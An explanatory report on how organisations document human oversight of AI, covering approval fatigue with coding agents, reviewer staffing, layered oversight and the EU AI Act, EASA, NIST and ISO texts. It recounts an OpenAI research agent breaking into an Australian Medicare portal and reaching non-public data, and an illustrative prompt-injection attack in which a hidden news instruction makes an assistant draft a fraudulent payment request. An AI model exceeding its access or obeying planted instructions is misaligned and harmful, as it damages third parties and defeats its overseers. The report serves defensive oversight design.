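According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97 percent of these requests. That figure alone does not show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent if only one command in a thousand were dangerous.

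Anthropic ran a more informative test with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each tester's session with the agent, Anthropic replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command came early in a session and about 5 percent when it came after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

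Anthropic published these results to support a product change that replaces most permission requests with the automated check. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. The company also does not report how often the testers or the check refused actions needlessly, so the comparison is incomplete. Still, with a hit rate of 13.6 percent, "a person approves every action" would be a poor basis for a safety claim.

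The same company's users reject 39 percent of the plans that the agent proposes before starting work. They have the same authority in both cases, so something else must explain the difference. It may be partly because a developer can read and understand a plan, while a command such as "python3 setup.py" doesn't show what the script will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that approval requests typically show the command rather than its effect on the user's files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it examines. In 80 of them, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request contained too little information. Users may also reject plans for reasons of taste unrelated to danger.

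*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who did not. The sample was not representative and the answers were self-reported, but people have little reason to exaggerate their own carelessness.

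Scrutiny of the code itself may also decline with experience. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes submitted by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in each person's earlier reviews to 36.8 percent in their later ones. Comments on specific lines fell by 22 percent from the reviewers' earliest reviews to their latest. Over the same months, approval of changes written by humans in the same projects fell. Yu and colleagues think the best explanation is habit under a growing workload. But they had no direct measure of code quality, so reviewers may have been responding sensibly to better code.

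*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) similarly warns that repeated approval of permission requests may reflect fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust. It also points out that an agent can stay within its permissions and still do more than the task required. A developer may approve twenty reasonable steps without deciding on the overall result.

Users can approve an agent's actions less closely and still keep control. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic data in which new users automatically approved everything in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Interruptions also rose, from about 5 to 9 percent of work steps. Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This can be a good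 use of authority when the developer is watching and can undo the action, but it doesn't help when a command deletes the only copy of a database in a second.

A useful template entry would therefore state how many requests a developer handles a day, what each request shows, and what share of planted dangerous commands the developer refuses. It would also separate reversible actions from irreversible ones, so that human approval can concentrate on the latter. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, more than half of the answers about what would justify greater autonomy were about making agents' actions limited, visible or reversible.

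Handing approval to an automated check also changes the responsibility entry. With Anthropic's check switched on, the developer no longer sees most commands before the agent runs them, so they can't refuse a dangerous one that the check allows. If the form still lists the developer as responsible for every action, the employer has to correct it and name someone who can test the check, tighten its rules and switch it off.

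## How should the organisation and its layers of oversight be described?

A person testing an agent's automated check needs dedicated time, access to the logs, and a manager who will accept a slower product if the check has to become stricter. The employer provides these conditions, so they belong in the template's organisational entries. Gaube and colleagues do not include a separate prompt for incentives there, although they warn that productivity targets can reward staff for accepting AI outputs quickly instead of examining them.

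Consider an insurer whose AI system proposes a decision on each of 10,000 claims a month. The entries below are invented.

| Topic | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Reporting lines | The claims reviewer reports to the head of claims, and the systems engineer to the head of technology. |
| Staffing | One full-time reviewer with 150 hours a month for reviews. No cover for leave. |
| Time per case | The procedure requires three minutes. |
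| Incentives | The reviewer's bonus depends on closing claims within two days. Nothing depends on errors caught. |
| Escalation routes | The reviewer phones the engineer about repeated errors. Outside office hours, nobody answers. |
| Dependence on vendors | Only the vendor can change the model or restore an earlier version. It promises a reply within one working day and gives no notice of updates. |
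| Written procedures | Claims manual, last revised before the insurer bought the system. |

A phrase such as "the vendor provides support" would be true of this insurer, but it would omit that the system could process about 450 more claims before the vendor replied to a call about a fault.

### A staffing check

Simple arithmetic shows whether the insurer's staff can do what its procedure requires:

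Reviewers needed = (cases × minutes per case) / (60 × hours per reviewer)

Reviewing ten thousand claims a month at three minutes each takes 500 hours. If each reviewer works 150 hours a month, the insurer needs 3.3 full-time reviewers. It employs one, so nobody can follow the procedure as written.

The reviewer could look at every claim for 54 seconds, or give three minutes to 3,000 claims and leave the other 7,000 unread. If the reviewer picks the 3,000 at random and catches 80 percent of the errors in them, the reviewer catches only 24 percent of errors overall. A safety claim that used the 80 percent figure would overstate the overall share caught more than threefold.

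Even 3.3 reviewers may be too few. If one claim in twenty needs a further 20 minutes, the insurer needs 4.4 reviewers. If 4,000 claims arrive in the week after a storm, reviewing them would take 200 hours. Each reviewer has about 35 hours a week, so the insurer would need almost six that week. The entry should therefore cover the busiest period as well as the average.

Emergencies need their own estimate because people can take ten minutes to observe, understand and act correctly in a crisis, according to Johnsen and Park (2025) in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*. They drew on literature, expert interviews and accidents in industries such as transport and oil and gas, so the figure is a rough guide for planning. They also recommend assessing boredom alongside heavy workload, because people with very little to do may handle surprises badly.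 Hiring more reviewers than the work requires could therefore leave them bored and less able to respond when something unexpected happens.

### Work as imagined and work as done

Safety specialists call a job as the procedures describe it *work as imagined*, and the job as people do it *work as done*. Rasmussen found that people never follow rules exactly, so the two will always differ somewhat. At the insurer they have to differ a great deal, and the staffing check cannot show which shortcut the reviewer has chosen.

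Johnsen and Park describe the redesign of a ship's bridge that began with work as done. The designers interviewed the people who used the bridge, observed them at work and studied the personal adaptations they had made. They also tracked users' eye movements and tried out designs in simulators. An insurer can use simpler versions of the same methods:

- *Logs* record how long each claim stayed open and what the reviewer did with it. They might show that half of all claims were open for less than ten seconds. They can't show whether someone read a claim that was open for three minutes or went to make coffee.
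- *Observation* might reveal that the reviewer opens claims above £5,000 and approves the rest in batches. But people often work more carefully when someone is watching.
- *Interviews* can uncover the reason, perhaps that the head of claims asks every Friday how many files are left. Staff may keep quiet about shortcuts if they expect to be punished for them.

The insurer learns most by comparing the methods, since each has a different weakness. If the reviewer describes reading every claim but the log shows batch approvals, someone needs to ask the reviewer again, preferably not the reviewer's manager.

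The template entry should then give both versions, with dates and sources. It could read: "Manual: three minutes on every claim. Practice in October: about three minutes on claims above £5,000, batch approval of the rest. Sources: log, two days of observation, one interview." The shortcut may be sensible, because errors on small claims cost less. In that case the insurer can make it the official rule and drop any statement that a person reviews every decision. If small claims matter too, the insurer has to hire more reviewers or put fewer claims through the system.

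### Three kinds of oversight

Even a reviewer with enough time sees claims one by one. Suppose the system's error rate rises from 2 to 3 percent. Someone who handles 100 claims a day would get about three wrong ones a day instead of about two, which could easily be chance. Over 10,000 claims, the number would rise from about 200 to about 300, far more than chance would explain, but only someone who looks at the totals would notice.

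Gaube and colleagues therefore treat real-time, systemic and compliance oversight separately, and each kind comes with its own interventions.

In *real-time oversight*, the overseer can halt the system or change a single output before harm occurs.

In *systemic oversight*, overseers monitor the system over days, weeks or longer for problems such as drift, a gradual change in how well a model performs. They can recalibrate, retrain or redesign the system, or change the task, the staff or the organisation. At the insurer, the right response to a rising number of missed errors might be a second reviewer rather than a new model.

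*Compliance oversight* enforces regulations and contracts. In a hospital, a compliance officer might require a model to be retrained in response to patients' reports. Gaube and colleagues define it as real-time monitoring, but their form for air traffic control also includes scheduled audits and investigations after serious incidents.

### One fault in air traffic control

That form shows how a problem can pass from one kind of oversight to another. Each air traffic controller guides the aircraft in one sector of airspace, and supervisors watch several sectors. AI tools predict traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, warn of collisions and recommend routes that avoid them. The form lists failure modes such as wrong input data and a recommendation that solves one conflict but creates another.

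Suppose the wind data stop updating, so the tool misjudges where aircraft will be and recommends a turn that takes a plane away from one aircraft and towards another. The fault is hypothetical, but the roles and powers in the table come from the published form.

| Role | Signal | Decision | Authority in the form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | The recommended route does not fit the radar picture or the flight strips (short records of each flight's plan) | Reject the recommendation and give the pilot another route | May override the AI in their own sector and instruct pilots |
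| Supervisor | Controllers in two sectors report similar bad advice | Switch off the recommendations, return to manual procedures and split the busiest sectors | May disable faulty systems, redistribute work and call technical staff |
| Safety engineers and AI developers | Logs of the wind estimates and route calculations, and a replay of the incident | Trace the fault to the wind data, repair the data feed and test the change | No entry |
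| Compliance staff | The incident report, the audit records and the engineers' test results | Decide whether the evidence is good enough to approve the system again | May demand evidence, order corrections, and approve or suspend systems |

The controller has to act within minutes, because aircraft cannot stop while someone investigates. The repair takes much longer. According to Gaube and colleagues, changes to these systems often have to go through several weeks of simulation without an incident before anyone uses them. Controllers would have to work without the recommendations during those weeks, so the organisational entry should provide for enough staff to do the work manually. The staffing check applies here too, with the extra minutes that each flight then needs.

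The published form also leaves two questions of authority open. One entry lets both controllers and supervisors disable a faulty system, while another has supervisors making decisions about switching systems on and off. If a tool became dangerous while the supervisor was absent, a controller could read these entries as either allowing or forbidding them to disable it. The form itself lists unclear responsibilities between controllers and supervisors as a risk. It lists duties but no authority for engineers and developers, so a reader cannot tell whether they may put a repair into service themselves.

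The handovers also need entries. Two controllers who each reject one odd recommendation may give it no further thought. The supervisor can see a pattern only if controllers have a quick way to report rejected advice and a rule about when to use it. For example, the rule could require controllers to report, before the end of the shift, any recommendation that would have caused a conflict, which someone can check against the logs.

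### Layers that fail together

An organisation with three kinds of oversight may not have three independent chances to catch a fault. If each kind missed 20 percent of faults, independently of the others, only 0.8 percent of faults would get past all three, or 8 in 1,000.

Now suppose the engineers and the compliance staff rely on the same log, and half of each group's misses happen because the log lacks the relevant record. Both groups then miss the same 10 percent of faults for that reason. Even if the controllers' misses remain independent, about 22 faults in 1,000 get past all three kinds of oversight, nearly three times as many as before. Each kind still misses 20 percent on its own, so testing the three separately would not reveal the problem.

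The air traffic control form contains several such links. Engineers and compliance staff both depend on logging and replay tools, and the form lists delayed logging as a failure mode. Supervisors are part of real-time oversight, but they are also among the experienced controllers who test the AI and decide how to use it. A supervisor who trusts the tool too much could therefore leave it running during a shift and later judge that it works well.

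Incentives can have the same effect. All three kinds of oversight in the form have a goal related to traffic flow. Controllers put it second to safety, engineers balance it against safety, and compliance staff must check the organisation's own traffic targets. Pressure from senior managers to reduce delays would push all three towards keeping a doubtful tool switched on.

However, the form includes some protection against shared failure. The controllers' warning system compares the AI's predictions with the actual movements of aircraft on radar, so stale wind data cannot cause errors in both the AI and the warning system. The form also requires clear separation of compliance and operational roles. An employer can apply the same ideas by giving compliance staff their own sample of cases and a manager whose bonus does not depend on output.

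Completely separating the kinds of oversight would be expensive and would make coordination harder, since engineers and auditors need to discuss the same events. A practical entry would list which data, people, suppliers and targets the kinds of oversight share, and what the organisation would still notice if one of them failed.

### When an agent acts faster than people can review

A controller has time to compare a recommended route with the radar, but the supervisor of an AI agent may not have time to check its actions. Suppose an agent takes two actions a second and a person needs ten seconds to understand each one. Reviewing an hour of the agent's work would take 20 hours. If something went wrong and the person needed the ten minutes that Johnsen and Park observed in crises, the agent would take another 1,200 actions in the meantime.

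Oversight is difficult partly because of speed and partly because interacting models or agents can produce behaviour that is hard to interpret, even if each action looks harmless. Gaube and colleagues, citing Samir Passi's 2025 paper *Agentic AI has a Human Oversight Problem*, accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible for such systems. They suggest that these systems may also need guardrails that people build before deployment.

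The argument is weaker when an agent has to wait for approval. An employer can require approval only for actions such as payments and deletions, so that the agent's speed no longer matters for them. But if 1 percent of the agent's 7,200 hourly actions need approval and each takes a minute to judge, the reviewer faces 72 minutes of work every hour and would fall behind or start approving without reading. Most of Anthropic's paid testers let a dangerous command through, so requiring approval is not a sufficient safeguard on its own.

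In *The Missing Layer*, Kumar and Jha (2026) recommend limits that software can check while the agent is running. They illustrate the idea with an invented financial firm, where an assistant drafts emails to clients using news from an outside service. An attacker hides an instruction in a news article, and the assistant drafts an email that urges a client to send money to the attacker's account. The client's manager is busy and has trusted the assistant for four months, so he sends the draft with minor edits. Compliance staff notice the problem in their daily review, after the money has gone.

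Kumar and Jha argue that the firm needed a rule allowing news content to inform a summary but not to produce advice to act. They would combine such rules with limits on how fast an agent may act, required approval for high-stakes actions, and a design that keeps the system safe while it waits for a person's judgement. Their software for enforcing these rules is still a prototype. The rule in their example is easy to write once the attack is known, but an employer would have to think of it beforehand.

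Automated stops can limit the damage from problems that nobody anticipated in detail, for example by suspending an agent after it is repeatedly denied access. They will sometimes interrupt good work, and the system needs a safe state to stop in. In air traffic control, for example, many organisations keep basic backup systems that let every aircraft land if the main systems fail.

People can also examine the agent's logs later, when they have more time, but random samples rarely catch rare events. If one run in a million includes a break-in, a random sample of 10,000 runs has about a 1 percent chance of including one. Reviewers therefore have to search all the logs for particular signs, such as a refusal followed by an unusual request. Later review also cannot recover money or data that have already left the organisation.

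### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government released to parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, the agent found a way to run instructions on the portal's server through the public reporting interface, without an account or password. It retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI reported finding no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

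The breach took place on 19 June in Australia, which was still 18 June in the United States. The intervals below use Australian dates.

| Period | Length | State of affairs |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | OpenAI had not yet recorded the breach |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI knew, but had not told the Australian government |
| 10 to 11 September | Almost 36 hours | OpenAI's email waited in an inbox for security tips from the public |
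| 11 to 15 September | 4 days | Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, assessed the report and confirmed the weakness |
| 15 to 19 September | 4 days | The news had still to reach the Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security bodies |

Staff checked the inbox once a day, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). The email waited longer than the 24 hours a daily check should allow, so work as done differed from work as imagined here too. But constant monitoring would have saved less than two of the 92 days, because most of the delay came before OpenAI sent the email.

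The first 54 days show the weakness of reviewing runs afterwards without a fixed schedule. OpenAI found the breach while examining past training and evaluation runs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that this review followed the revelation that OpenAI's agents had hacked another company, Hugging Face. Without that incident, OpenAI might have taken longer to find the breach. It also could not count on the Australians to notice. At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

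Kwon also said that OpenAI stayed silent for 29 days because it wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting those affected. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* adds that staff saw the breach as a technical matter and so looked for technical counterparts. Both are reasonable instincts for a security engineer, but an escalation entry has to override them by setting a deadline that runs from the first suspicion and naming the senior people on both sides who must be told.

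Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now notifies affected parties even when it doesn't fully understand what happened. It also monitors models in training in real time, with an alarm for unintended use of the internet, and he said this let OpenAI report a later breach to the state of New South Wales within 48 hours. That is much faster than 83 days, but it is one case, described by the company itself. He didn't say how many breaches the alarm misses.

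Thorough later review is also expensive. Information Age reports that by October, OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of records with the help of its own models. Most employers could not afford to do the same for their agents, so they have more reason to keep the agents' permissions narrow.

No outside rule would have set the deadline for OpenAI. In September, the company said the industry had no clear standard for reporting unintended AI behaviour, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. The Australian government has accepted a recommendation to make immediate reporting compulsory, but Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* notes that disclosure is still up to the companies. Until that changes, each organisation has to set its own deadline.

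### An honest entry for an agent

The following invented entries show what a company could write instead of "human oversight at all times" for an agent that researches public data.

| Field | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Real-time oversight | Nobody reviews single actions before they take effect. Payments, deletions and messages to outsiders are exceptions and wait for approval. |
| Limits set in advance | The agent may read public pages and download published files. It may not log in, upload files or send commands to a server. |
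| Automated stop | Software suspends the agent after any attempt to exceed these limits. In the last monthly test, it stopped 18 of 20 staged attempts. |
| After a stop | The agent loses network access at once. The engineer on call responds within 15 minutes and is the only person who may restart it. |
| Later review | Every Monday, an engineer from another team searches all logs for refused requests and unusual commands, and reads every record of a stop. |
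| Notice to outsiders | Within 24 hours of a suspected intrusion, the head of security phones the affected organisation and the national cyber security agency, even if facts are missing. She calls again until a named person confirms receipt. |
| Known gap | A harmful action that triggers no stop may go unnoticed for a week, or for longer if the search misses it. |

The limits in this entry refer to kinds of action because a list of permitted websites would not have been enough in the Medicare case. A research agent has good reason to visit a public statistics portal, and the trouble began with the kind of request it sent there. In the test, 2 of the 20 staged attempts got through, so a company that cannot accept an intrusion going unnoticed for a week has to tighten the limits, search the logs more often or keep the agent off the internet.

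## What do regulators and standards require to be written down?

The company in that example wrote its entries voluntarily. Regulators and standards bodies require or recommend some of the same information for other AI systems, but each document covers a different part.

The European Union's AI Act has the widest reach. Most of its duties concern *high-risk* systems, a category that includes software for screening job applicants. The Act divides those duties between the *provider*, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, which uses it professionally. In aviation, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, a March 2024 concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), sets out what the agency expects from companies that want approval for an AI system.

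The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, covers how an organisation manages its AI systems as a whole. Condition 12 of British nuclear site licences applies to everyone whose duties may affect safety, whether or not they use AI.

| Text | Status | Competence | Authority | Responsibility | Procedural constraints |
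|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 (providers) | Law; applies from 2027 or 2028 | Overseers must be able to understand, monitor and interpret the system | Overseers must be able to override and stop the system | Oversight measures for the deployer to carry out | Measures must suit the risk, autonomy and context of use |
| AI Act, Article 26 (deployers) | Law; applies from 2027 or 2028 | "Necessary" competence and training | "Necessary" authority | Assigned overseers; duties to monitor, suspend and report | "Necessary" support; use according to the instructions; logs |
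| AI Act, Article 27 (some deployers) | Law; applies from 2027 | No separate item | No separate item | Oversight measures; internal governance | Processes, period and frequency of use |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | Guidance | Expected expertise of each end user | Share of authority between end user and AI | Roles and responsibilities of each end user | Scenarios, division of tasks, operating limits |
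| NIST framework | Voluntary | Processes for operator proficiency | Means of switching the system off | Roles in oversight | Processes for oversight |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary standard | Evidence of competence | Authorities of relevant roles | Responsibilities of relevant roles | Resources and processes for use |
| Nuclear licence, Condition 12 | Binding on licensed British sites | "Suitably qualified and experienced" people | "Duly authorised" people | Control and supervision of operations | "Adequate arrangements" |

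### When the AI Act's duties begin

In July 2026, the European Parliament and the Council postponed the high-risk duties through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), reports that the Omnibus was published on 24 July and entered into force three days later.

The new dates, shown in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, depend on why a system counts as high-risk. Systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, must comply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I must comply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The interview-scoring system belongs to the first group, and a tool that looks for bleeding in head scans would normally belong to the second because it is a medical device. The amended law, reproduced in *Obligations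 of providers and deployers*, keeps the original wording on the competence and authority of overseers.

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, have been drafting prEN 18229-1, a standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. Once the Official Journal of the EU lists a finished standard of this kind, authorities presume that a system built to it meets the corresponding requirements of the EU AI Act, but providers who follow a draft don't get this presumption.

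### What the provider has to supply

Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions for use that cover the system's intended purpose, accuracy, known risks and oversight measures, including anything that helps people interpret the output. The provider of the hiring system would presumably have to warn employers that poor audio causes transcription errors.

Article 14 concerns the design of the system. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, people must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The adopted law sets out five abilities that the system has to give its overseers, which is more detail than the 2021 proposal contained, as *EU AI Act human oversight* points out. Overseers must be able to:

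- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on such systems
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state

A provider can support the last two with a field for overriding a score and a button that halts the module. Awareness of over-reliance is much harder to build into software, and it may not help much, just as warnings about poor audio helped little in the video-interview experiments.

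The text of *Article 14* published by the European Commission allows the provider to build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. The second option lets a provider turn its assumptions about staff into instructions. For example, the provider of the hiring system could specify that a trained person must listen to the recording before any rejection.

An employer would then have to take appropriate steps to follow that instruction, because *Article 26*, in the European Commission's version, requires deployers to use a system according to its instructions. But the same article leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, so the employer could plausibly argue that someone has to listen to the recordings, but that it decides who does so and how many files they handle a day.

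### What the deployer has to arrange

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This requirement touches all four dimensions of the template. Competence and training fall under one dimension, authority is another, and assigning oversight creates a responsibility, which is the third. "Support" could include time, tools and backing from managers, and the lack of any of these is a procedural constraint, the fourth dimension. However, the article does not define these terms or explain how an employer should judge what is necessary.

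These conditions apply only to overseers. An employer could not properly name the untrained clerk as its overseer, but it could keep the clerk and appoint a trained colleague to review a sample of rejections each month. Whether that would be enough depends on Article 14, which requires oversight measures to be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. A monthly sample seems weak protection for an applicant who loses an interview today, but the Act sets no minimum frequency for reviews.

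Article 26 also does not expressly require the deployer to write down who the overseers are or why they are competent. Without such a record, though, an employer would struggle to convince an inspector that it had complied. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, reports that teams tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that it is enough. A chart can show that the technician reports to the head of technology, but not whether the technician may stop the module on a Sunday.

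If a deployer has reason to think that a system may present a risk even when people follow the instructions, Article 26 requires it to suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. It must also report serious incidents immediately, starting with the provider. An employer can meet these duties reliably only if a particular person has the authority to suspend the system and knows whom to call. The published hiring form leaves out that authority, so an employer that copied it would not be ready to meet these duties.

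Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs, where they control them, for at least six months. These logs may be poor evidence of oversight. If the hiring system logs each score and final decision, but not whether the manager opened the recording, no one can tell from the logs whether any review took place.

Employers must also inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. Deployers of Annex III systems that make or assist decisions about people must tell those people that the system is being used, so the deployer would have to tell the job applicants that a system is scoring their interviews.

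### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 is the closest the AI Act comes to requiring a completed template. It obliges certain deployers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they deploy it. *Recital 96* identifies them as public bodies, private organisations that provide public services such as education and healthcare, and some others, such as banks and insurers.

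The assessment begins with the deployer's own processes, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems* shows. In the version adopted in 2024, the full list consists of:

1. the processes in which the deployer will use the system
2. how long and how often it will use the system
3. the kinds of people and groups likely to be affected
4. the specific risks of harm to them
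5. how the deployer will implement human oversight, following the instructions for use
6. what it will do if the risks materialise, including its internal governance and complaints procedures

The 2024 text also requires the EU's AI Office to produce a template questionnaire for this purpose. The affected groups and the complaints procedure would be useful additions to the published hiring form. But the list has no separate item for the competence or authority of the people involved. A town council could appear to cover the fifth item by writing "a trained manager reviews every score".

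The duty also depends on the kind of organisation and system. *Article 27*, as published by the European Commission, covers only systems that are high-risk because of their use, under Annex III. The town council would have to complete an assessment for the hiring system, but an ordinary private retailer with the same software and the same untrained clerk would not. A public hospital would have to assess the hiring system but not the head-scan tool, if that tool is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

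### EASA's list of end users

In its first objective, CO-01, EASA asks the applicant (the company seeking approval) to list the *end users* who will interact with the system, with their roles, responsibilities and expected expertise. The description of expertise includes the applicant's assumptions about the users' training, qualifications and skills. In CO-02, EASA then asks for each end user's goals and main tasks.

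Under Objective CO-04, the applicant documents a concept of operations that covers realistic scenarios, the division of tasks between people and AI, the intended operating conditions, and known risks. The scenarios must include times when the system performs badly. For the air traffic tool with stale wind data, the applicant would have to describe what controllers do once the recommended routes stop making sense. Under CO-05, the applicant also documents how it collected and used end users' views during development.

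EASA wants this description early partly because it helps the applicant collect representative data for training and testing the model. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that authorities ask applicants about basics such as the human role before discussing detailed routes to approval. It adds that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that authorities could ask whether the expected role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations.

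Objective CO-01 accepts assumptions about the expertise of the controllers who will use a tool, which makes sense because the applicant may know little about them. A control centre can then compare those assumptions with the expertise of its own staff. The objective itself does not require the applicant to prove that real controllers match them.

### EASA's levels of AI

CO-01 does not mention authority, which comes in under objective CL-01, where the applicant classifies the system. The classification depends on what the AI does and how much authority the end user keeps, except at Level 0, which is for automated information that has no link to decisions. The examples below are EASA's, except for the one at Level 1A.

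| Level | What the AI does | End user's authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps to gather or analyse information | Full | Predicts traffic for a controller |
| 1B | Helps the end user choose between options | Full | Suggests a radio frequency, which the user accepts or changes |
| 2A | Acts automatically; the end user directs it and can check every decision | Full | Continues an automatic landing, which the pilot can abandon |
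| 2B | Takes some decisions fairly independently; the end user can intervene in every action | Partial | Works as a virtual co-pilot that shares tasks with the pilot |
| 3A | Decides and acts; the end user can override it where safety requires, after an alert | Limited | Flies a fleet of drones that one person supervises |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no end user involved | Not applicable | None given |

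A system gets the highest level that any of its functions reaches, and the applicant should choose the higher level if in doubt. The air traffic tool described earlier predicts traffic (1A) and recommends routes (1B), so it would be Level 1B. If a new version sent routes straight to aircraft unless the controller objected, it would move to at least Level 2A. The controller's work would change from choosing routes to catching bad ones, and the expertise expected under CO-01 should change too.

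The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to the higher levels. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it argues that humans must remain the only decision-makers and warns against rules that give AI even limited authority in safety-critical work. EASA's answer at Level 2 is that the end user can still intervene in every action and remains accountable for the operation. But the pilots have a point about Level 2B, because a pilot with partial authority and full accountability could easily be blamed for the virtual co-pilot's decisions, especially if there was little time to intervene.

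EASA also uses "authority" more narrowly than the 2026 template does, to mean the ability to make decisions without approval from the other member of the human-AI team. A controller could have full authority over the AI in this sense and still need a supervisor's permission to switch it off. The air traffic form of Gaube and colleagues leaves unclear whether the controller needs that permission, and a correct EASA level would not settle it.

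### Which aviation texts are binding

None of this is binding law yet. EASA describes its objectives as a first set, and its suggested ways of meeting them as neither definitive nor detailed. For now, it also won't accept machine learning in items that need the highest levels of assurance.

EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 3 for consultation in June and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds Level 3 and further AI techniques. EASA still called it a proposal in its September conference paper.

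EASA intends its November 2025 rulemaking proposal, NPA 2025-07, to carry the requirements of Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act into aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, to apply the general framework to the rules of each part of aviation. In its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023), EASA already expected the Act's requirements to reach aviation through aviation's own rules.

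Section 2 contains Articles 13 and 14, which cover what a provider must supply and build. Section 3 contains the deployer's duties, in Articles 26 and 27. An airline or control centre should therefore look for the equivalent of "necessary competence, training and authority" in aviation rules on staff and training, not in this proposal.

### Voluntary texts from NIST and ISO/IEC

NIST's framework consists of briefly stated, voluntary outcomes. MAP 3.4 calls for "defined, assessed, and documented" processes for operator proficiency, and MAP 3.5 uses the same words for human oversight. GOVERN 3.2 calls for policies that distinguish the roles and responsibilities of people who work with AI from those of people who oversee it. MANAGE 2.4 calls for ways to override or switch off a system that behaves differently from its intended use, and for people to be assigned responsibilities for this and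 understand them.

The word "assessed" requires more than a description. A company that writes "operators complete an annual course" has defined and documented a process, but it still has to find out whether the course works. However, NIST sets no pass mark and leaves the assessment to the company.

ISO/IEC 42001 is also voluntary, but an outside auditor can certify an organisation against it. It requires the organisation to decide what competence people need for work that affects its AI, ensure they have it, and keep evidence. Competence can be based on education, training or experience. The radiologists in the mammogram study would probably have easily qualified as competent on that basis, even though they followed so many wrong suggestions.

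ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on assessing an AI system's impact on people and society. It partly overlaps with Article 27 and can be used by organisations in any country. ISO/IEC 42105, a guide to human oversight, was still a draft in 2025.

### A nuclear licence condition

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation enforces a stricter rule, which is not specific to AI. Under Condition 12 of the site licence, only suitably qualified and experienced people may perform duties that could affect safety. Where appropriate, the operator must also appoint "duly authorised persons" to control and supervise operations. The condition therefore requires the people with authority over the plant to be competent for that duty, whereas the AI Act lists authority and competence without connecting them.

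AI may change what "suitably qualified" means. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, warns that operators may have to act as intelligent supervisors who can diagnose an AI system's faults as they emerge. An operator who has run a plant safely for twenty years may never have needed that skill. The report also recommends analysing the whole system, including its people, before the AI component. This advice is not a requirement, but an organisation that introduced AI would have good reason to check its list of qualified staff against it.

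### Description or proof of performance

Responsibility appears in every row of the table and competence in all but one. The entries on authority cover three different things, although they look equally complete. Article 14 requires a way to override the system, EASA's levels divide decisions between a person and a machine, and Article 26 and Condition 12 concern a person's position in an organisation. An employer could satisfy the first two and still have a technician who is afraid to override the system.

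The texts are vaguest about procedural constraints. None of the items in the table specifically requires an organisation to record minutes per case, daily quotas or what it pays bonuses for, although these largely determine whether people can use the competence and authority they have. The insurer with a single claims reviewer could accurately describe its processes, roles and training without disclosing how little time the reviewer has for each claim.

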